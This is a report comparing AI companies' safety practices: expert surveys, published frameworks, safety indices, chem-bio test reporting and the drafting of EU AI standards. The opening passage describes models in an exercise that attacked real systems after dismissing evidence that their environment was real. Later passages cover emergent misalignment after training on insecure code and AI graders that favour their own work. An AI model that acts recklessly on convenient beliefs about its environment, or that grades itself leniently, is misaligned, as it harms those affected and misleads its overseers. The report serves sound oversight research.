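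In a simulated copy of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models may be safer, but they took harmful actions only after generating text that correctly described the environment as simulated.

Anthropic's first explanation also proved too generous to the models. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. A closer study found that Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real, and that clearer evidence did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the proof was unambiguous. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Both explanations justified better sandboxes,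 but only the second gave the company a reason to add tests for biased reasoning and recklessness before releasing a model.

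## Surveys and audits of which safety practices AI companies share

The case histories record when the first company adopted each practice. To learn whether the others followed, researchers have to compare companies at a single point in time.

Health researchers compare hospitals and regions in the same way. They call differences in care "unwarranted variation" when patients' needs and preferences don't explain them. If surgeons in one town remove tonsils three times as often as surgeons in the next, and the children in both are equally healthy, some children are probably having needless operations or others are missing useful ones. Some differences have good reasons, but researchers can't always tell from medical records which ones do. Närhi and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether British doctors who gave fewer steroids to their oldest COVID-19 patients were using sound judgement.

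AI companies also differ in ways that could justify different practices. A company whose model can't write working attack code has less need for cyber safeguards. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't filter what people type into their own copies. Different practices are harder to justify when companies sell similarly capable models in the same way.

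### What experts wanted in 2023

In April and May 2023, before any company had published a safety framework, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed experts on what the leading AI companies should do (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). They invited 92 people from companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Each of the survey's 50 statements proposed one practice.

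On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6 percent disagreed. Agreement reached 98 percent for seven practices, including dangerous-capability evaluations, red-teaming and outside audits. Support was weakest for notifying other companies, which averaged 0.4 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

Agreeing took little effort, since respondents spent a median of 11 minutes on the survey and did not have to rank the practices or weigh their costs. The researchers had taken many of the statements from companies' existing or planned practices, which may be why company staff were more favourable (1.54 on average) than academics (1.16). People who agree that companies should commission audits may also have very different audits in mind.

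### What the published frameworks contain

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). For the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked the 12 published frameworks for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
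|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The last element is called elicitation. For example, testers may use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and give it helpful tools. Without elicitation, a dangerous model can score below the threshold meant to trigger stronger safeguards.

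The frameworks also cover different risks. According to METR's list, 11 of the 12 cover biological weapons, six cover AI that automates AI research, and only two cover manipulation. Some of these differences may be warranted, but few companies explain them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 got more than 10 percent for explaining what they had left out. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a company left out a risk because its models don't pose it or because nobody considered it.

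METR's comparison is also a year old. METR's *Published company policies* lists five newer versions of Anthropic's framework alone.

A framework can include an element without committing the company to much. Stelling and colleagues therefore scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with each criterion scored from 0 percent (not mentioned) to 100 percent (exemplary). METR had found accountability measures in all 12 frameworks, but seven of the frameworks scored zero for internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

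The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

By these figures, a typical company could triple its score, from 18 to 54 percent, by copying its rivals' practices. The remaining 46 points are for things that no company had fully written down. For example, all 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on having a process for discovering unforeseen kinds of risk. Adoption is most uneven in governance, perhaps because some companies have borrowed arrangements from older industries and others haven't.

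The ceiling is probably somewhat too high. Scoring involved judgement, so taking the highest of 12 scores on every criterion also selects the scorers' most generous judgements. Some provisions that suit Anthropic would not suit a smaller company. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results on nine companies, and sent each company a questionnaire. Five replied. Staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas and passed it to seven outside experts, who graded companies in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the areas. The table shows four of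 the six:

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | D− | F | D |
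| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | D− |

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

Companies adopted two of the practices that 98 percent of experts had endorsed in 2023, dangerous-capability evaluations and independent review, to very different degrees. The three leading companies all documented their dangerous-capability evaluations, and Meta had run more than before, though four of the nine companies gave the reviewers almost nothing to assess. Hardly any company had arranged a truly independent review of its evaluations. One likely reason is that a company can run its own tests without giving outsiders any say in how it interprets the results.

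None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index assessed. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Looking for unwarranted variation between companies can't reveal this gap, because they all share it.

Companies can also become more alike by lowering their standards. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached specified dangers, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. The four companies may now differ less, without any gain in safety.

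Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection has some merit for indicators such as protecting a model's safeguards against retraining, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it agreed to produce when it signed the Seoul commitments.

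Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. The indicators reflect this. They include whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire. The experts could weight indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely they agreed. These choices probably can't account for the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but the 0.01-point difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

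Companies' replies to the previous edition, from December 2025, were less specific. American Bazaar quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company shares its frameworks and evaluations to help advance industry standards. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what seemed to be an automated message.

### How companies report chemical and biological tests

Medical researchers have a checklist called CONSORT, which sets out what a report of a randomised trial should include. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed something similar for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts, some of them from frontier developers. The checklist covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and has 28 items in six groups:

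| Group | What the report should include, for example |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test relates to, the result that would cause concern, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how testers drew out its abilities |
| Performance | Average or best scores, the margin of error, and the number of runs |
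| Baseline | How well human experts did, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and how long staff had to study the results before release |

If a detail could help an attacker, STREAM allows the developer to give it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement instead. STREAM covers only how tests are reported, so a company could satisfy every item and still have run a poor test.

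In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison is a baseline and can't show whether companies now follow it. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample question or a full account of elicitation.

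Individual tests met far fewer criteria than that combined total. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met, at least in part, 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

Some of these differences are clear examples of unwarranted variation. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, and nothing about their models explains why they reported the results differently. Google DeepMind gave the margin of error but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

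Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI gave the virology test to o3 and an older model, o1, in an easier format where the model picks a single correct answer. It reported that both scored 59 percent, which suggests no progress. When the test's makers later required every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The makers had not yet published their recommended format when OpenAI wrote its report, but OpenAI could have warned readers that its own format might hide an improvement.

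Reed and colleagues all helped create STREAM, though they asked the companies to comment on the scores. They scored only three reports and chose companies that were unusually open about these tests. Other developers had published less detail or no report, so the industry as a whole was probably further from the standard.

STREAM deals with what a model can do. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the public also needs to know how well its safeguards work, and companies have no agreed way to judge that. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) contains seven recommendations. Companies would test safeguards on shared benchmarks and report how easily attackers can get past them and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. They would do this for each major way they offer a model, because its safeguards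 may differ between customers. They would also specify how the safeguards must strengthen as the model becomes more useful to an attacker, and give vetted scientists special access with extra oversight.

Safeguards differ between AI developers, as do the reports on them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found that some developers lacked defences their peers already used (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

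### Written policy and actual conduct

Most of this evidence comes from what companies write about themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on how well their public record shows they have kept eight promises from 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

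By contrast, METR found measures to protect weights in 11 of 12 frameworks. The two samples differ, but the results would be compatible even if they didn't, because a company can promise to protect its weights without publishing how. Sometimes it has good reason not to publish, since the details would help thieves. A score of zero means that outsiders have no evidence of protection, but the company may still protect its weights.

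The public record sometimes shows that a company broke a commitment. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results.

Companies have also become less willing to disclose. Researchers at Stanford ask developers to submit reports on their own transparency, and 74 percent of those contacted agreed in 2024 but only 30 percent in 2025 (Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Between those years, Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Disclosure is also poor for AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 agents had their own published system card.

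### Assessors inside the companies

People with access to a company's internal records don't have to rely on what it chooses to publish. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

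Such a team could measure adoption directly. If a company's framework requires tests before every release, assessors could list all the models the company released in a year, including those it released only to its own staff, and search the logs to see whether the tests ran, whether they finished in time, and whether anybody overruled the results. A company that released ten models and finished the tests in time for seven would have an adoption rate of 70 percent, a figure nobody could calculate from the framework alone. Assessors at different companies would need to use the same definitions for their figures to be comparable. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

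METR has not yet published such a figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks after the announcement, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and described what was missing where it could. Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust, though METR has less reason than Anthropic to reach a flattering conclusion.

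Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued a month before the announcement that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges also quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's conditions for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation, but that condition doesn't cover social ties.

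METR's lack of authority to stop a dangerous release matters most if the public expects it to do so. Assessors can count how often staff run a test without that authority, although fear of losing access could make them cautious about publishing a poor result. Selection is a bigger problem for measuring how widely practices have spread, because the companies that invite assessors in are probably those that expect to do well. Anthropic had the highest overall score from both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, so an audit there would reveal little about practices at DeepSeek or Mistral.

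## How long technical standards and codes for AI take to write

AI companies differ in their safety practices partly because they have few shared rules to follow. In Europe, these rules can be harmonised standards or codes of practice. The bodies that write these documents record the date of each step, so researchers can measure precisely how long writing them takes.

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC), write many of these standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, some of them outside the EU. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose experts write drafts for the national bodies to vote on.

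### Where the six years go

In March 2026, politicians discussing trade barriers in the European Parliament heard that a European standard takes eight years on average. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, a policy brief written in reply, gives a 2024 average of 6.1 years for harmonised standards and divides the time into three stages. "Home-grown" standards start in Europe, while others build on work by the international bodies ISO and IEC.

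| Stage | Who is responsible | Home-grown (years) | Based on international work (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | European Commission | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Drafting | CEN and CENELEC, with checks by the Commission's consultants | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Submission and citation in the Official Journal | Both | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sum of the stages | | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The sums don't exactly match the 6.1-year average because the brief combines drafting times from CEN and CENELEC's own records with other figures from a Commission evaluation.

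The 6.1 years also include some of the time the Commission spends preparing its request. From the finished request to citation, a standard developed in Europe takes about 4.3 years and one based on international work takes about 5.6 years.

CEN and CENELEC blame much of the delay on the extra procedures for harmonised standards. The Commission's consultants check drafts against the law, and the text goes back to the committee if their review is negative. Without these checks, drafting takes 2.6 years for standards developed in Europe and 2.7 years for standards based on international work.

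By these figures, harmonisation adds about 1.8 years to a standard based on international work, probably because a text negotiated worldwide seldom fits European law closely. It adds only half a year to a standard developed in Europe, so removing the checks would still leave most of the drafting time. Some of that half-year may also come from experts arguing longer over a text that will have legal force.

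The brief also says that CEN and CENELEC account for around half of the total time. Their drafting time plus the 0.3 years they take to submit a finished standard makes up 57 percent of the total for home-grown standards and 64 percent for the others.

### EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act

EN 18286 deals with quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. Its main users are providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or running critical infrastructure. The draft covers design, testing, data, suppliers, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. The standards expert Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the AI Act.

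| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| October 2024 | JTC 21's proposal to write EN 18286 wins approval |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| October 2025 | Their technical boards adopt emergency measures |
| 30 October 2025 | The draft goes out for public enquiry |
| 22 January 2026 | The enquiry closes without enough support |
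| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes, and the standard passes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard takes legal effect after citation in the Official Journal |

The two missed deadlines come from *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Both are consistent with official accounts. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had announced publication by 30 July, and the Parliament's timeline also puts the citation in October.

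The longest interval in the table is the 17 months between the Commission's request and the start of work on this standard. The Commission made this request before legislators had finished the AI Act, which was published in July 2024. Experts could not write precise instructions for complying with a law whose text was still changing.

In the meantime, an international standard on a similar subject, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. Adopting it in Europe would have saved a lot of drafting, but in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that it did not fully match the AI Act.

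The European Commission later explained that the two texts differ fundamentally in their idea of risk and their purpose. International management standards generally deal with risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets companies choose from a list of controls, and Smith points out that a harmonised standard can't leave such choices to the provider. Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of their work, because the draft EN 18286 has an annex showing how the two standards correspond.

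The first deadline was never realistic, because CEN and CENELEC had only 23 months from the request, and drafting a harmonised standard of their own takes 37 months on average. When JTC 21 could start on EN 18286, six months remained.

### The emergency measures

After the second missed deadline, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on what they called an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before public enquiry.

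In an enquiry, the national bodies vote on a draft and send comments, and a formal vote on the revised text usually follows. The boards' emergency measures also allowed a draft that passed its enquiry to skip the formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication.

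EN 18286 could not use this shortcut because the draft did not get the required level of approval at the enquiry, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. It had to go through a formal vote, which CEN's record of the standard's progress, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows closed on 11 June 2026. The extra round took nearly five months, but it let national bodies that had objected in January see a revised text before the standard gained legal force.

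The last stage, citation, took three months from adoption, compared with an average of more than a year. The Commission had prepared by having about a dozen officials review all the AI drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Commission officials also observed the committee's meetings, and the Commission chose to assess the finished standards itself instead of relying on outside consultants.

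EN 18286 took 41 months (3.4 years) from the request to legal effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted it 15 months after the first deadline, but it still took less time than the average home-grown standard, which takes 4.3 years. This case may make the system look faster than it is, since few standards get so much political attention and the other AI standards in the same request are taking longer.

The 41 months are counted from a political request, unlike most of the medical lags. EN 18286 also sets out management procedures that other industries have used for decades. After a safety finding made in 2023, several years might pass before the Commission requested a standard that could include it.

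### How late standards delayed the law

The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, provisionally agreed on one in May 2026 and gave final approval by July.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
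|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amending law cites the late standards as one reason for the change. *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also mentions how much preparation companies needed and considerable geopolitical pressure to reduce the burden on technology companies. So legislators might have postponed the rules even if the standards had been ready.

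The Act does not require anyone to use harmonised standards, so the rules could in principle have applied without them. But each provider would then have had to interpret the Act's general terms itself, and might have learned of a mistake only when a regulator objected. EN 18286 took legal effect ten weeks after the rules were originally due to apply, and it covers only one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

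The remaining standards may arrive only shortly before the new date. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that the enquiry on the risk management draft was due to close on 30 July 2026, and that enquiries on the drafts about bias and data quality were expected in September. EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to its legal effect. At that pace, the risk management standard would be ready in about April 2027, and the other two in about September 2027 if their enquiries also lasted 12 weeks. Companies would then have three months to apply those two. Drafts that pass their enquiry could skip the formal vote, which could save several months.

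### A code written in less than a year

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover general-purpose models as such. The Act has a separate chapter for those models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for it. If the Commission requested one now and the work took the average time for a standard developed in Europe, the standard would be ready in about spring 2031.

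The Commission relies instead on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Drafting began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, just over nine months later. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, wrote the code. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on three drafts, and model providers attended extra workshops with the chairs.

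The code still missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. It was quicker to write than a standard mainly because the people consulted did not have to agree to the text. After each round of comments, the chairs decided what to change. No national standards body voted on the code, although the Commission and the member states assessed the finished version and found it adequate.

| | Code of practice | EN 18286 |
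|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Independent chairs, after consultation | Experts in a standards committee |
| Who approves it | The Commission and member states | National standards bodies, then the Commission |
| Time to write | 9 months from first meeting to final text | 21 months from approved proposal to adoption |
| Legal benefit | A recognised way to show compliance | A presumption of compliance |

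The chairs could also work quickly because much of the material already existed. Companies' safety frameworks already included several main elements of the safety chapter, such as capability evaluations. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and one of its chairs, Yoshua Bengio, also leads the International AI Safety Report. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how the code's rules on who must manage risk inside a company reflect best practices from other safety-critical fields. However, the code does not grade the evidence for each measure.

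Some of the work the drafters saved had to be done later. The same Commission publication came out in October 2026, 15 months after the code, to explain how companies should interpret just one of its commitments. It concentrates on the measure that requires a company to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. This measure most needed clarification, and the publication adds a detailed checklist. A standards committee might have argued about those details before publishing a standard.

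Most leading Western developers signed the code in summer 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in another way that they comply.

Signing the code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard would. According to the Parliament's timeline, the code can't provide a presumption of compliance, although the Commission presents it as a comparable practical tool.

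The code is easier to revise. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews, particularly as standards emerge, and a revision would not need a vote by 34 national bodies. But existing signatories would have to accept the new text, and a company that disliked it could leave. The risk of losing signatories may discourage the drafters from adding expensive requirements soon after a finding appears.

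The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. By late November, it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Because the code was written quickly, companies had a common text to follow for a year before the Commission could penalise them.

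### Starting with a better draft

A committee can finish a standard sooner, without weakening the final vote, if it starts with a good draft. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST began piloting what it calls "zero drafts". Its staff collect views from anyone interested, write a preliminary standard and pass it to a private standards body, which takes it through the usual consensus process. The first subjects included how to document models and datasets and how to test AI systems. People without the time or money to attend years of committee meetings can influence the text by sending comments to NIST.

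EN 18286 took 12 months from the approval of the proposal to the public enquiry, so a ready-made draft could have saved at most a year of the 41 months, and less if the committee had rewritten it. A draft would not have shortened the 17 months before work began or the two rounds of voting.

The European Commission wants larger savings. On 7 October 2026 it proposed a new law on standardisation, which it estimates would cut the average time from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the main changes:

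- Requested standards would have clearer deadlines.
- Companies could use interim documents to help show compliance while experts finish the full standard.
- Outside organisations could contribute to urgent or highly specialised work, and the Commission could make more use of specifications they had already written.
- If a standard failed to appear or was inadequate, the Commission could fall back on "common specifications", which it adopts itself.

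Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal. Parliament and the Council still have to examine and adopt it, so it will probably come too late for most of the current AI standards.

Most of the two-year saving could come from faster administration rather than shorter debate. If every standard moved from adoption to citation in three months, as EN 18286 did, the average would fall by about 0.9 years. Halving the time the Commission takes to prepare a request would save another 0.85. Together these changes would save almost 1.8 years without shortening the drafting. Preparing a request includes consulting consumer groups, trade unions and others, so the Commission would need to take some care in halving that stage.

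Common specifications would put more pressure on a slow committee than deadlines alone, because its members would lose control over the text. CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the AI standards, and the main consequence was that companies got more time to comply. The AI Act already allows common specifications, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to use them at that stage and was considering guidance to fill the gaps instead.

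### What a faster process could lose

The case for a slow process is that objections improve the text and that companies are more willing to follow a standard they helped to write. The emergency measures put some of these benefits at risk. Working group members outside the small drafting team can comment on a nearly finished document but have less chance to shape it. If a national body finds a serious technical fault during a successful enquiry, the correction may have to wait for the next edition.

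The wait matters more for a harmonised standard than for an ordinary one, because once the Commission has cited the standard, companies that follow it can claim the presumption of compliance even if the text is flawed. Member states or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation, but only after companies have begun to rely on it. CEN and CENELEC replied to such concerns that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders. The vote on EN 18286 partly supports their reply, because the national bodies were still able to stop a draft they did not accept.

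A slow process can also exclude people. Large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years, while a charity or small firm may not be able to. The Commission's evaluation of the present system found that the length of the work and the cost of taking part were among the main difficulties for organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. A shorter process could help these groups, provided that it did not leave the drafting to those already taking part.

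It is hard to know who sits on the AI committee now. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated it. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts in a March 2025 questionnaire. It added that the organisation representing small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286.

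Neither side can prove its case from the public record. The Commission has no official statistics on the experts' employers, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. An expert who counts as independent in the questionnaire may be a consultant with industry clients. Medical panels are expected to publish their members' interests, whereas European standards experts, under their code of conduct, are not supposed to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

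The code's faster drafting process drew a similar complaint. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaigners, again including Corporate Europe Observatory, were taking the Commission to the Ombudsman, saying that consultancies it had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

In the standards case, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on the committee's unpublished agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. But Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the same applies to drafting documents. The Commission argued that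 it does not, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, still called for more openness from the standards bodies. Anjinho suggested that the Commission use the means it has to encourage this, which leaves the decision largely with CEN and CENELEC.

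Publishing agendas, minutes and affiliations would add little to the 3.1 years of drafting. The Commission's main objection to releasing the documents concerned commercial interests and copyright rather than delay, so the process could become both faster and more open. The Commission's October proposal would partly achieve this through new transparency requirements and free access to finished standards.

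## How strong AI safety evidence is when graded by medical criteria

A medical panel rating the evidence behind the EU's code of practice would use GRADE. The panel would start evidence from randomised experiments at high and evidence from other comparisons at low, then check five reasons to lower the rating.

AI researchers have begun to borrow the method. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) reviews ways of deciding which model or how much computing each query needs, and applies adapted versions of the five reasons. The reviewers gave a starting rating of low to claims that one family of methods beats another, partly because the researchers in each study had chosen their own points of comparison. All of these claims ended with a rating of low or very low.

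Many safety experiments could start with a higher grade. A researcher can copy a model, train one copy with a safety fix and the other without it, and ask both the same questions. No medical trial starts with two identical groups of patients. Training still involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so careful researchers repeat it with different "seeds", the numbers that set those random choices.

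### Companies that grade their own models

One risk of bias in AI safety evidence is that the company selling a model often tests it too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest, in which safety staff may face pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early to meet a release date.

Outsiders can rarely check the results against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. The collection covers all kinds of benchmarks, not only safety ones, and honest differences in set-up can produce such gaps.

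Research papers may have the same weakness. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 27.8 percent, and Navaie classified the papers alone.

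The grader can also be biased. Researchers often use an AI model to score another model's answers, and sometimes its own. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a paper on conversations about images, eleven models graded their own and one another's work. All eleven favoured their own, by an average of 2.6 points. Differences in strictness were far larger, with the most lenient grader's scores averaging 32 points higher than the strictest's.

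A GRADE rater would ask whether the bias could have changed the particular result. A developer has little discretion to score generously when a test only records whether a program ran, but much more when somebody must decide whether an answer was harmful.

### Findings that hold for some models and not others

Results on emergent misalignment, the malicious behaviour that training on insecure code can cause, are a good example of inconsistency. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, the model from the original study. They then trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Only two of the 12 showed the effect with both seeds, and three more showed it with one.

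Both consistent cases had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If size explains the disagreement, a panel could rate the evidence for large and small models separately. Earlier studies had found hints of a link with size, so the link is more credible than a pattern noticed only after the results were in. But a third model, as large as the larger of the two, showed the effect with only one seed, so size isn't the whole explanation.

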